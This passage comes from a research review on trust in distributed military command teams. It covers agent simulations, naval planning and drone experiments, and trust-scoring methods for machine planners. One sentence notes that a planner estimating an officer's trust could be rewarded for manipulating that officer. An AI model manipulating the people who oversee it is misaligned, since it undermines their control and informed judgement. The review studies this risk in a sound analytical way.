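The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.10, up from about 0.08 at the start. The agent has more evidence than before but is slightly less certain, because the new evidence contradicts its favourable first impression.

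For willingness, the agent averages its earlier belief with what it has observed and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain:

new willingness = (old estimate / old variance + observed value / observed variance) / (1 / old variance + 1 / observed variance)

The starting estimate is 0.5 with a variance of 1. If South's agent has shown a willingness of 0.2 with a variance of 0.25, the new estimate is (0.5 + 0.8) / (1 + 4), or 0.26.

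An agent can send only one fact to one neighbour at a time, so it uses these beliefs to rank its neighbours. It sends facts first to those it considers both willing and competent, then to those it considers competent but less willing. After this update, South's agent would probably move down North's list and receive facts later, if at all.

The agents are slow to doubt a colleague's competence because their initial belief about it counts as much as 11 facts. Their initial belief about the colleague's willingness is so uncertain that a few consistent observations can outweigh it, so they are quick to doubt that. Chan and colleagues do not present these starting values as measurements of people.

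#### Initial trust, bias and disturbed communications

Chan and Adali (2012), in *An agent based model for trust and information sharing in networked systems*, earlier used ELICIT to track how agents' trust changed with varying levels of initial team trust, biases and communication disturbances. Their version separated trust in a colleague's competence from trust in its throughput, which delayed messages can reduce. It then converted the trust values into labels that controlled what the agents did.

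The 2013 update rule helps explain why each of these conditions matters. If an agent started with the counts reversed, at 1 valuable fact and 10 worthless ones, it would rate a colleague's competence at 0.09. The colleague would have to send nine valuable facts in a row to raise the rating to 0.50. Meanwhile, the colleague would rank low on the agent's list and receive little in return, which could make it less willing to keep sending facts.

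Bias has a more lasting effect. Suppose an agent wrongly dismisses one valuable fact in five. Even if a colleague sends only valuable facts, the agent's rating of that colleague will settle near 0.80. More evidence will not correct it, because the agent misjudges the new evidence in the same way.

An agent can also underrate a colleague that shares freely. Half of the facts in the main simulations were noise, so a colleague that passed on everything would seem very willing, but its competence rating would fall towards 0.50. A force that orders its members to share information before checking it might therefore damage their reputations for judgement, unless recipients know about the order.

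When communications are disrupted, a colleague can seem unwilling to help. In the 2013 model, an agent expects colleagues to return favours and eventually turns to someone else if one does not, even if that colleague had no time or no working link. A bad radio connection could therefore cause cooperation to break down.

Chan and Ivanic (2010), in *Connections between communications and social networks using ELICIT*, show how hard it can be to distinguish lost messages from reluctance to share. They simulated lost messages by lowering the probability that an agent would share a fact when it tried to, but the same change could represent a reluctant colleague. In some early runs, the group's average score on four questions about an attack held up as more messages were lost. Chan and Ivanic attribute this to extra copies of the facts that they had unintentionally distributed. Duplicate information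 might protect a group against distrust in the same way, because a fact withheld by one member can still arrive from another.

#### Which structure copes best with unwilling members?

Chan and colleagues compared three of the NATO arrangements using 20 agents and 200 facts, 100 of them valuable, and averaged 20 runs for each setting. When willingness was low or moderate, the collaborative and edge arrangements gathered more of the valuable information than the coordinated one. Each fact had more routes through these two arrangements, so one unwilling agent was less likely to block it. The edge arrangement needed many more messages, however, and took longer to reach its final level.

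The researchers also tried sets of 100 to 50,000 facts, with willingness fixed at 0.6. Knowledge grew faster in the hierarchy than in the edge arrangement but levelled off at a lower point, partly because some valuable facts never reached the commander.

The comparison favours the edge arrangement in one respect, because Chan and colleagues measured what the commander knew in the hierarchies but what the best-informed of the 20 agents knew in the edge. One agent can have nearly all the facts while the others have far fewer, so this measure cannot show that edge agents had a common picture from which to plan. A fairer test for distributed planning would measure how much every planner knew, or how far their pictures agreed.

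The comparison is also only partly about trust. In the hierarchies, team members sent everything upwards, and their willingness and competence stayed fixed. Only edge agents used beliefs that changed during the run to choose whom to share with. The results for low willingness in a hierarchy therefore show the effect of members failing to report, whatever their reason.

#### From rules to real officers

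*TANDEM* (Adali, Chan and Cho, 2015) turns these ideas into an open-source framework. It is unrelated to an older target-identification simulation of the same name. The framework works with networks of any shape, and agents' trust in one another can change with activity on the network. Researchers can vary agents' abilities, relationships and connections to see which most affects the group.

Simulations like these can reveal consequences that are not obvious from the rules, such as how extra routes protect against unwilling members, but they cannot show that the rules are right. If researchers program agents to send less to colleagues they distrust, distrust will reduce sharing in the simulation whether or not it does so among officers. An officer who distrusts a colleague might still report everything because of orders or because lives are at stake, or might share more than usual to persuade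 a colleague whose judgement seems poor.

In 2013, Chan and colleagues were still working to check parts of their model against experiments on cooperation. Validation is also a difficulty in the wider field. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024), a paper on using simulated people to study trust, calls for careful examination of whether such simulations are valid. Kalluri (2026) writes in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* that there are few validated tools for predicting how well human-robot teams will perform.

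### Naval planners who could not see each other's plans

*Maritime Operations Centers with Integrated and Isolated Planning Teams* (Hutchins, Kemple and colleagues, 2010) reports a Naval Postgraduate School experiment that came closer to distributed planning. It studied the staff who plan upcoming naval operations. In a crisis, a headquarters may set up a separate planning team of specialists, who can concentrate on the problem but may lose touch with other planners who need the same ships and aircraft.

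The 24 participants were students at the school, nearly all from the Navy or Marine Corps, in six teams of four. Each person planned for one of two sea areas, for either the next day or the day after. They assigned tasks to task forces, and a program worked out which ships and aircraft each task force should use. All four planners drew on the same forces, so one person's assignment could leave another short. Over four two-hour sessions, they learned of damaged equipment and took on a second area without extra forces.

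The planning software showed planners in integrated teams everyone's assignments, but showed those in isolated teams only their own, so they had to ask the others through a chat system. It still warned isolated planners when it had already recommended the same ships or aircraft for someone else's task.

Hutchins and colleagues scored each plan by comparing its expected results with what the commander had asked for, giving more weight to important tasks. In the last two sessions, the integrated teams averaged 106.75 and the isolated teams 103.67. The difference of about 3% was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the analysis seems to have treated 24 sets of results from only six teams as independent. Planners in the same team affect each other's results, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

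Isolated planners also reported a heavier workload, averaging 42.89 compared with 33.69. In one analysis, this difference was significant at the 5% level only with a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.10. A second analysis gave a p-value below 0.03 without a one-tailed test, but it seems to have treated each planner's four ratings as independent.

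The researchers did not vary trust or report any measure of it. Isolated planners lacked information because the software hid it, and they may have trusted one another completely. Their chat messages suggest they were trying to make up for what they could not see, since the share of messages about working together rose from day to day. In the integrated teams, that share fell once the planners had settled into a routine.

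The experiment therefore gives some evidence that planners who cannot see each other's work make slightly worse plans, even when they are willing to share the missing information by talking. Distrustful planners might do worse still, because they would have less reason to ask and might not believe the answers.

Closer relationships do not guarantee better plans, however. In an earlier experiment in the same programme, Hutchins and colleagues compared teams that had a separate cell for intelligence and surveillance with teams that spread those specialists among the planners. Members of the mixed teams felt more united, but the teams with a separate cell produced more effective plans. The researchers think working in parallel mattered more for that highly structured task. Feeling united is not the same as trust, but the result is a reason not to judge a planning team by how well its members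 get on.

The naval planning task could also test whether distrust itself causes planners to work from different pictures of the situation. Researchers could arrange for one planner's early reports to prove wrong in some teams and right in others, then ask the other planners how much they trust that planner. All teams would then receive the same accurate reports from that planner. The researchers could record which reports the others used, rechecked or ignored, what information they sent back, and how often planners claimed the same ship.

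## How trust in one part of a network spreads to others

An officer can lose trust in a machine planner without ever using it. Suppose an officer in the south tells an officer in the north that the southern planner keeps sending vehicles to areas they have already searched. The northern officer now has some indirect experience of that planner, gained from a colleague's report rather than from using it. If the northern planner runs the same software, the northern officer may begin to doubt it too, although it has made no mistakes.

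Trust has spread here from one person to another and from one machine to another. Either kind of spread can help a force if the fault is real and the machines share it, but it can also lead people to leave a sound planner unused because of a problem somewhere else.

### A model of how reports change trust

In *TIP* (2023), Guo, Yang and Shi present the Trust Inference and Propagation model for teams of several people and several robots. Kalluri calls it the first mathematical framework for such teams. The model extends Guo and Yang's earlier model of one person working with one robot, from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020).

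Both models treat a person's trust in a machine as a Beta variable. Trust can take any value from 0 to 1, and two numbers determine which values are likely. The first, *a*, counts the person's good experience with the machine, and the second, *b*, counts the bad:

expected trust = a / (a + b)

Chan and colleagues used the same kind of distribution for agents' beliefs about a colleague's competence. Guo and Yang chose it partly because trust ratings, like the distribution, have a minimum and a maximum, and partly because it matches earlier findings, including that trust stabilizes as a person keeps working with the same machine. Trust stabilizes in the model because each new experience is a smaller share of the total. One more unit of good experience raises trust from 0.50 to 0.55 when *a* and *b* are both 5, but only to about 0.505 when both are 50. In Clare's model, by contrast, the time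 constant for trust stays the same however long the operator has worked with the planner.

After using a machine, a person updates both counts:

new a = a + weight of success × share of successes

new b = b + weight of failure × share of failures

If successes and failures carry equal weight, trust eventually settles at the machine's actual success rate. If failures weigh three times as much as successes, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. A person who weighs failures this heavily would under-trust the machine however long they used it.

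Indirect experience works differently. The colleague reports their own trust in the machine as a number, and the person compares it with theirs. A higher number adds good experience:

new a = a + gain × trust in the colleague × (reported trust − own trust)

A lower number adds to *b* in the same way, though the gain may differ. The effect of a report therefore depends on how far the two people disagree and how much one trusts the other.

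For an example with invented numbers, suppose that North's officer has *a* = *b* = 5 for the planner in the south, so trust in it is 0.50. South's officer reports a trust of 0.8, and the gain is 4. If North's officer trusts South's officer at 0.9, the update is:

new a = 5 + 4 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 6.08

new trust = 6.08 / (6.08 + 5) ≈ 0.55

If North's officer trusts South's officer at only 0.3, *a* rises to 5.36 and trust to about 0.52.

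The equations have some questionable consequences. When a colleague's opinion matches one's own, neither count changes, although a person might reasonably become more certain on learning that someone else agreed. The update also does not directly account for how much experience a report is based on. A report of 0.8 from South's officer has the same effect after one schedule as after a hundred, unless North's officer trusts South's officer less for being new to the planner.

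Repetition is a more serious problem on a network. If South's officer reports 0.8 a second time without having used the planner again, North's officer's trust still rises from 0.55 to about 0.58. A complaint that reaches an officer through three colleagues could also count three times. People may well treat repeated reports as new evidence, but the experiment on the model could not show whether they do, because participants always used a drone again before each new report on it.

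### Testing the model with pairs of people

Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people. Each pair worked with two simulated drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60% accurate, for 15 sessions. In every session, each participant worked with one drone, chosen at random, to check ten locations for threats. The drone highlighted anything it detected, and the participant had three seconds to press "Danger" or "Clear".

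After each session, participants saw how many correct choices they and their drone had made. They rated their trust in that drone from 0 to 1 and sent the rating to their teammate. Then they rated their trust in the teammate's drone and in the teammate.

The researchers fitted the model to each participant's ratings and compared it with a version that left out indirect experience. The table shows the typical error (the root-mean-square error) on the scale from 0 to 1:

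| Drone | With indirect experience | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 0.057 | 0.085 |
| 60% accurate | 0.082 | 0.107 |

The improvement was statistically significant for both drones. The model fitted most participants closely but failed to fit those whose trust swung up and down from session to session.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The full model has six parameters for each participant and drone, and the simpler version has four, but the researchers had only 16 ratings to fit them to. They also judged both versions on the same ratings they used for fitting, and extra parameters nearly always improve such a fit. Fitting the model to the first ten sessions and predicting the last five would be a stricter test.

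The simpler version was also easy to outperform because it assumes that trust in a drone stays fixed whenever the participant works with the other one, so it cannot explain any change in those sessions. Participants did change their ratings, but they had just seen their teammate's rating of the same drone, and some may have moved their answer towards it without changing their minds. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a colleague's rating affects what people say about a machine they have not just used, but less evidence about whether they would rely on it differently. Guo and colleagues did fit the values in their model to people's answers, whereas researchers who simulate human-robot teams typically choose values that seem plausible or suit a theory, according to Kalluri.

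The model also assumes that people report their trust truthfully. This was reasonable in the experiment, where both members of a pair earned the same performance bonus. In a headquarters, an officer who wants a new planner may exaggerate the faults of the current one, and the officer who bought it may play them down. The model assumes, too, that people can express their trust as a single number, but one number hides differences between tasks. If South's officer reports 0.5, North's officer cannot tell from it which schedules to check.

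### One unreliable machine among several

In the propagation model, each machine has its own counts, so one drone's failures never directly affect trust in another. Several experiments suggest that people instead show a pull-down effect, in which one unreliable machine lowers their trust in reliable ones that work alongside it. Psychologists call this pattern system-wide trust, and contrast it with component-specific trust, in which people judge each machine on its own record.

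*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reviews the early experiments. Keller and Rice had people fly a simulated unmanned aircraft while watching two gauges for system errors, each with an automated aid. An unreliable aid on one gauge reduced trust in the reliable aid on the other. The unreliable aid made up half of that system, so later experiments used four gauges and then eight. With eight gauges, a single aid that was 70% reliable still affected trust in the other seven, and false alarms had a stronger effect than missed errors.

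Rice and colleagues then looked for the effect in two online surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight, and some of them read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust in other devices on the aircraft, including the autopilot and the landing gear. A second survey, in which 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light, gave a similar result. People who said they felt more negative when automated devices fail lost more trust in the devices that had not failed, and these feelings accounted for about a fifth of the variation in lost trust. Age, gender, education and the other characteristics in the surveys did not predict the loss.

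The surveys do not show that participants were wrong to trust the landing gear less. An aircraft whose oxygen masks drop without cause may be badly maintained, and participants knew nothing else about it, so their lower trust could have been sensible.

The same question arises when machine planners share software. Suppose South's planner produces a bad schedule, and the cause is equally likely to be a faulty sensor in the south or a flaw in the program that both planners run. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that North's planner is right 95% of the time if the program is sound and 75% of the time if it is flawed. North's officer should now expect it to be right about 85% of the time, halfway between the two. If the officer's trust drops to match that estimate, it is well calibrated, and only a larger drop would be a pull-down error. If engineers then trace the problem to the sensor,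 trust in North's planner should recover completely.

Swarms are a harder case because each robot adjusts its movements to those of its nearest neighbours, so one failing robot can disrupt others. In an online experiment for *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) varied how many robots in a swarm were failing. Participants were less willing to rely on a swarm with more failing robots, even after the researchers allowed for how well it found targets. Participants also thought it explored and found targets less efficiently. The researchers recommend displays that show both the swarm's condition and its performance, so that people don't abandon a swarm that still works.

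#### Fighter pilots and their drones

Most of this research did not use people who operate such machines for a living, so Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues repeated the test with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator. Dolan (2024) reports the results in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Mator and Piper describe the design in more detail in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*.

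Each pilot flew six missions with four drones. In four missions, one drone fell behind in the formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the problem, after which an air battle manager pointed it out by radio. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to attack a valuable ground target, then rated trust in each drone and the mental effort it required.

The unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, but it did require more mental effort. Pilots reported less effort for drones they trusted more. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no significant difference.

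Lyons told Dolan that the study had found no evidence of the pull-down effect, but that it was one study with a small sample and needed replication. With 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The task also made the drones unusually easy to tell apart, because the error was visible, brief and confined to one aircraft, and someone named that aircraft if the pilot didn't notice the error. Planners on a network often see only a poor joint schedule and have to work out which machine caused it.

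More recent evidence supports the effect. In Jackson's (2026) *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones on their way to a goal while also managing an automated collision warning. One drone was perfectly reliable, but participants trusted it less and used it less when the other had low reliability.

These experiments cannot establish that expertise protects pilots from the pull-down effect, because they differed in more than their participants. Jackson compared drones that were 60% and 90% reliable, and participants had a second task, whereas the pilots saw at most one short lapse per mission. An experiment that gave pilots and novices the same faults and workload would show whether expertise makes the difference. Until then, designers have reason to make clear which machine has failed and why, since people cannot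 judge machines separately without that information.

### Does distrust of a machine spread to the people around it?

A machine planner usually joins a team that already includes people. If the people distrust it, they may take over its work, neglect their own and get in each other's way. They may also come to trust each other less.

#### A fuel truck operator that players took for a machine

In *Automated Intelligent Agents*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Colebank (2008) studied how trust in one part of a network spreads to others. The participants were 36 military officers in 12 teams of three. They played C3Fire, a game in which a team directs fire, water and fuel trucks to put out a spreading fire. A research associate joined every team as the fourth member and operated the fuel trucks.

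Each team played twice. In one game, the associate sat in the same room as the rest of the team. In the other, the associate secretly played from a separate room, and the team believed an automated agent was operating the fuel trucks. The associate followed the same script both times.

Players rated their confidence in the fuel truck operator at 4.17 out of 5 when they thought it was a person, and at 3.19 when they thought it was a machine. They also interfered more with the supposed machine, giving its trucks 103 orders across the 12 teams, compared with 12 for the supposed human's trucks.

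Orders to all teammates' trucks rose from 56 to 188. Excluding the fuel trucks, they rose from 44 to 85, so players also interfered more with their human teammates' trucks. Longer games may explain part of this increase, since games averaged 14.8 minutes with the supposed machine and 12.3 without it. Players' confidence in their human teammates did not differ significantly between the games. Colebank suggests that players busy correcting the fuel trucks left their own unattended, and others then stepped in. Distrust of one member can therefore disrupt how a team divides its work without making people distrust each other.

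Players did not talk to one another about the agent, which surprised Colebank. Everyone could see the fuel trucks on the map, so each player could lose confidence in the agent independently. Under the propagation model, such a team would have little indirect experience, since nobody was reporting their trust. Planners in different headquarters see less of each other's machines and would depend more on reports.

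The name "automated agent" does not fully explain the lower confidence. Teams that started with the supposed machine rated it at 3.72 before playing, not far below the 3.94 that other teams gave the supposed human, but their rating fell to 3.06 during the game. Players seemed to expect a machine to drop its current task and respond at once, although they would wait for a person to finish. The associate also sent a few messages when playing as a human but none when playing as a machine, and people may lose confidence in any teammate who never replies.

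The interference did not clearly harm the result. Teams put out the fire in 8 of the 12 games with the supposed human and 6 of the 12 with the supposed machine. A difference this small could easily be chance, but with only 12 teams, real harm could also have gone undetected.

#### Aircraft crews with a simulated machine pilot

Two later studies used a simulated ground station for a remotely piloted aircraft. One participant planned the route as navigator, and another photographed targets. Both believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was an experimenter using a limited vocabulary. The crew communicated by text.

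*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) followed 22 crews through ten missions over two long sessions. During the missions, displays failed and the pilot misunderstood messages. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack sent the aircraft towards enemy territory while the pilot sent messages denying it.

The researchers grouped the crews by performance and found that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than medium-performing ones on one question. Low- and medium-performing crews also trusted their human members less than high-performing crews did. For example, when participants rated how much they wished for a good way to monitor their human teammate, the average was 4.00 in low-performing crews, 3.40 in medium-performing ones and 2.50 in high-performing ones.

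This pattern could arise if distrust of the machine had spread to the people, but also if poor results lowered trust in everyone, or if people who distrusted each other from the start worked together badly. McNeese and colleagues leave the direction of cause open. They had no crews with a human pilot for comparison, so the study cannot show whether the machine contributed to the distrust between people. The differences are also uncertain, because they appeared in answers to some of the 25 questions, while the performance groups did not differ significantly in overall trust.

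Trust in the pilot also fell between the sessions, from 4.09 to 3.54. The second questionnaire came after the cyberattack, so participants had good reason to trust the pilot less. The paper describes the answer scale as running from agreement to disagreement in one place and from disagreement to agreement in another, which makes the averages harder to interpret.

In the second study, *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate in a Dynamic Task Environment*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues had 30 crews fly one routine mission and then four with technical failures. They report that during the missions with failures, the two humans came to trust each other more and the supposed AI pilot less. People who get through a difficulty together may come to trust each other more, even as they lose trust in the machine that caused some of the difficulty.

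This finding is uncertain because one detailed result contradicts it. Navigators trusted photographers significantly more in the routine mission than in the degraded ones. The failures also always came after the routine mission, so any rise in trust between the humans could be due to growing familiarity.

Bhatti and colleagues also counted how often crew members sent information before anyone asked for it. Both humans did this more in the degraded missions, and navigators sent the most to the pilot, even though trust in the pilot was falling. They had little choice, since the pilot could not fly the route without them. In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, by contrast, the less an agent trusted a colleague, the lower it placed that colleague on its list. That rule may fail where people need each other's contributions to finish the job.

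Together, the three studies do not establish that distrust of a machine makes people distrust each other. The C3Fire experiment has the best design for testing this, because every team played under both conditions. It found more interference between people, but no clear loss of confidence in each other.

### Trust in members and trust in the network

People can trust every member of a team and still distrust the network that connects them. Evans, Cianciolo and colleagues (2010) treat trust in teammates and trust in the network as separate forms of trust in *Modeling interpersonal trust in distributed command and control teams*, a study for the US Army Research Institute. They interviewed eight current or recently retired Army officers, watched about 60 students run a simulated division headquarters, and studied observers' notes from two multinational exercises.

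Trust in an individual depended on competence, character and dependability. Trust in the networked collective depended on these qualities and on how well the group communicated as a whole. One poor communicator could distort the group's communication, as could awkward software or a lack of shared reporting rules. Even American, British, Canadian and Australian officers who had worked together before had trouble with each other's terms and procedures. Trust in the collective is therefore more than an average of an officer's trust in its members, many of whom the officer may never have met.

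People usually spent more time with colleagues who meant well but lacked skill, showing them how to do the task or working through it with them. They kept their distance from colleagues they considered capable but lazy or self-serving. When the network seemed unreliable, people used it less and treated everything on it with great caution. They checked information with a trusted colleague, or left the network and dealt privately with people they knew.

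These reactions have different effects on a shared plan. Suppose North's officer thinks South's officer is bad at judging weather. North's officer calls South, and together they go through the fog report and correct the shared schedule. This takes time, but both still work from the same schedule. If North's officer instead thinks South's officer is hoarding vehicles, North's officer is more likely to avoid South's officer, and each may plan without the other's information.

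Distrust of the network can damage the plan even when the officers trust each other. North's officer, who suspects that the shared schedule is out of date, telephones a friend on South's staff and arranges to borrow a boat. Nobody enters the loan in the schedule, so South's machine planner still counts the boat as available and gives it another task. The schedule is now less accurate, which gives other people more reason to distrust it.

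Evans and colleagues describe a similar problem in a real system, the Iraq Reconstruction Management System. Every agency carrying out American-funded reconstruction was supposed to record its costs and progress in this database, but only some updated it regularly, so its information became old and incomplete. People then distrusted and underused it. A confusing interface added to the distrust by making the data seem to contain more errors than it did. The case shows that missing information can produce distrust. It is less clear how much this distrust caused agencies to stop reporting, since they may simply have been busy.

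The remedies also differ, since teaching one colleague to judge weather will not help if the fault lies in how everyone reports. Evans and colleagues saw no attempts to retrain a whole group that seemed to lack competence, but people did sometimes write and circulate common standards for sharing information. The researchers suggest that the causes of errors are harder to see in a large group than in one person's work.

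Circumstances can hide both forms of distrust. In one of the multinational exercises, people who saw their tasks as largely independent shared more information the more they trusted their teammates. Those who saw their tasks as closely linked shared information often regardless of trust, much as the navigators did with their pilot. Orders to use the network would also hide distrust.

Apart from the analysis of sharing in the exercise, this evidence is qualitative and preliminary. Evans and colleagues based their lists of behaviour on a few interviews and on exercises in which nobody deliberately varied trust. They planned to test the model with numerical data in later years.

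They also hoped to measure trust from communication records, for instance by comparing how often people use private and public channels. Huang and colleagues later proposed a similar idea, which they called distributed dynamic team trust. They argued that trust is spread across a team and changes as members interact, so researchers should study patterns of interaction as well as use questionnaires. Studying these patterns could reveal distrust of the network that questions about individual colleagues would miss. But one officer whom Evans and colleagues interviewed checked all new information regardless of trust, so a burst of double-checking may reflect habit instead of distrust.

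## Machine planners that use trust as an input

A machine planner can use trust in two ways. It can score the other nodes on the network (the vehicles, sensors, people and programs that might carry out a task) and give more work to those with good records, which protects the plan from unreliable nodes. It can also estimate how much an officer trusts the planner itself, to predict which proposals the officer will accept. Using these estimates can reduce needless interventions, but it can also reward the planner for manipulating the officer.

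### Scoring the nodes

The vehicles' auction in OPS-USERS treats every bid as reliable. Mikulski, Lewis and colleagues warn in *Trust Method for Multi-Agent Consensus* that treating all agents as equally trustworthy can compromise security or cooperation in military systems. Cho, Chen and colleagues (2013) use trust to assign tasks to nodes in networks shared by several partners in *Trust-Based Multi-objective Optimization for Node-to-Task Assignment in Coalition Networks*. Wang, Chen and colleagues develop a similar method in detail in *Trust-Based Task Assignment with Multi-Objective Optimization in Service-Oriented Ad Hoc Networks*.

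In their simulated network, a commander appoints task leads, who recruit other nodes. A lead announces a task, and free nodes reply with how busy they have been and how long they would take. The lead gives each bidder a score:

score = weight 1 × trust + weight 2 × spare capacity + weight 3 × speed

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, the weights add up to 1, and the highest scorers get the task. Trust is a Beta variable, as in the model of how reports change trust. Every node starts with one unit of good experience and one of bad, so its trust is 0.5. A success adds the task's importance, from 1 to 5, to the good experience. A failure adds the importance times a penalty to the bad experience, and the researchers varied this penalty from 0.1 to 10.

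Wang and colleagues compared this method with blacklisting, which bars a node after the lead blames it for a failure. The trust scores gave better results across a wide range of conditions and came close to what a lead with perfect knowledge of the nodes could achieve.

The formula can rank a node with low trust above one with high trust. With equal weights, an idle, fast node with trust of 0.2 scores (0.2 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.73. A node with trust of 0.9 but capacity and speed of 0.6 each scores 0.70. If a task must not fail, a designer could set a minimum level of trust or multiply by trust instead of adding it.

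A heavy penalty can also punish honest nodes. With a penalty of 10, a node that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.47, below a newcomer's score. The simulation avoids this problem by assuming that leads can tell who caused a failure. Real leads might not know whether the vehicle or bad weather was the cause.

A similar score could help choose between planning programs. *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, by Tate, Purvis and colleagues, describes a naval test network in which one program can request a task without specifying which other program will do it. The network routes the request, and designers can replace one program with another.

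### A capable node that gets no work

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task is worth 10 points. Node A has a capability of 0.9, meaning that it completes the task 90% of the time if it does what it promised, but its trust score is only 0.5. Node B has a capability of 0.6 and a trust score of 0.9. A planner that multiplies these numbers gets:

A: 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5

B: 10 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 5.4

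B gets the task. If A is in fact 90% dependable, its expected value is 10 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1, and the plan loses 2.7 points on average. The loss can recur with every such task, because A gets no work that could show its score is wrong.

One remedy is a trial task. On the current scores, the plan would lose only 0.09 points by giving A a task worth 1 point instead of 10. A needs a trust score above 0.6 to beat B. If A is new and has one unit each of good and bad experience, a single success worth one unit raises its score to 0.67. But if A has 50 units of each, it needs 26 such successes in a row to pass 0.6.

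The planner therefore needs a measure of how much evidence supports a score. *Trust Modeling in Multi-Robot Patrolling* (Pippin and Christensen, 2014) calculates a confidence value, which is the share of the Beta distribution that lies within a chosen distance of the trust score. With a distance of 0.1, confidence in the new node's score of 0.5 is 0.20, while confidence in the same score after 50 units each of positive and negative evidence is about 0.96.

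Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, uses this uncertainty to decide when to run a trial. The planner draws a random value from each node's distribution and gives the task to the node with the highest value. If B's score is treated as certain, A gets the task about 40% of the time when A is new, but only about 2% when it has 50 units of each kind. A commander might allow such draws only for tasks that can safely fail.

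In *Trust and Performance in Human-AI Systems for Multi-Domain Command and Control*, Pentland, Daggett and colleagues recommend a broader version of this method for military command. Each member would also learn from the results of others, so each would need to run fewer trials. They cite a study of 5.8 million transactions on a stock-trading site, in which groups whose choices followed the method beat the best individual forecasts by almost 30%. Unlike a planner choosing who will guard a convoy, traders can afford many small losses and soon learn the result of each trade.

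Trials can also mislead. If A were only 50% dependable, it would pass a single trial 45% of the time. It would then take larger tasks from B, with an average loss of 0.9 points per task, until a failure lowered its score again.

#### Patrol robots that keep some of their work

Pippin and Christensen reduce the workload of a robot with low trust rather than excluding it completely. In their system, each robot repeatedly visits its own set of places, and a monitor records the longest gap between visits. A robot whose gaps are far longer than those of its trusted teammates receives a unit of bad experience. Once its trust is low enough and confidence in that score is high enough, a neighbour takes over one of its places. The robot continues to patrol the rest, so the monitor can keep collecting evidence about it. If its trust recovers, it gets all its places back.

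The monitor has to allow for the change in workload. A helper has farther to travel, so the system does not penalise it for longer gaps. The slow robot has less to do, so short gaps alone do not prove that it has recovered. The monitor therefore also checks its average time between visits.

Pippin and Christensen tested the system in simulation and with small indoor robots, one of which they deliberately slowed. They found that the trust model improved the patrol. The experiments suit the method because visits are frequent and easy to count. A planner may need much longer to check whether a node was right about a rare event, such as an attack.

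### False reports

The patrol robots report their own visits, and Pippin and Christensen assume that they do so truthfully. Wang and colleagues assume that some nodes are malicious, and they list four ways in which these nodes can exploit the scores:

- **Bad-mouthing:** giving bad reports about a good node so that it loses work.
- **Ballot-stuffing:** giving good reports about a bad node.
- **Self-promotion:** exaggerating one's own speed or spare capacity in a bid.
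- **Opportunistic service:** working well to build up trust, then failing when it does the most damage.

Machine planners guard against false reports mainly by giving less weight to reports from nodes with low trust. In a simplified example with invented numbers, North's planner has 5 units of good experience with node A and 2 of bad, so its trust in A is 5 / (5 + 2), or 0.71. Another node then reports ten failures by A. If the planner counts them in full, its trust in A falls to 5 / (5 + 12), or 0.29. If its trust in the other node is 0.1 and it counts only a tenth of the failures, its trust in A falls to 5 / (5 + 3), or 0.63.

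Weighting a node's recommendations by its task score works poorly against a patient attacker. A malicious node can earn a high score by doing its own tasks well, then lie about other nodes, and the high score gives those lies more weight. Wang and colleagues recognise this danger, and one of the alternative designs they list scores a node's recommendations separately from its work. Separate scores would also help with honest nodes, since a reliable vehicle may be a poor judge of other vehicles.

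The same attacker can exploit trial tasks by passing every small test and then failing the first important task. Weighting experience by task importance helps, because success on a task of importance 1 adds a fifth as much trust as success on a task of importance 5.

Pentland and colleagues propose trust networks, which are encrypted databases that record where each piece of data came from, who may use it and what users have done with it. These networks do not score nodes or assign tasks, but their records could show a planner that several reports share one source. In the incident over Iraq that Blatt witnessed, such a record might have shown that the target came from a restarted computer and not from the squadron that passed it on. It would not show whether a correctly labelled report was true.

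### Planning when the person's trust is hidden

A good plan can also fail because a person rejects it. Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013), in *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, warn that operators may interrupt vehicles whose behaviour is correct but unfamiliar. In their simulations of vehicles on patrol, learned tactics worked better than scripted ones when the threats changed, but people found the learned tactics hard to interpret.

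Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner that allows for such interventions. A robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for something, a person can let it continue or pick up the object instead. The researchers describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. It has these parts:

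- **State:** which objects remain on the table, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot knows the objects but not the trust.
- **Action:** the object that the robot reaches for next.
- **Observation:** whether the person intervenes and, if not, whether the robot succeeds.
- **Reward:** for a success, 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. A failure costs nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. An intervention scores 0.

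The planner keeps a probability for each level of trust and updates it after every observation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that high and low trust seem equally likely. A person with high trust would stop the robot from taking the glass 20% of the time, and a person with low trust 70% of the time. If the person stops the robot, the probability of high trust falls from 0.50 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.35), or 0.22.

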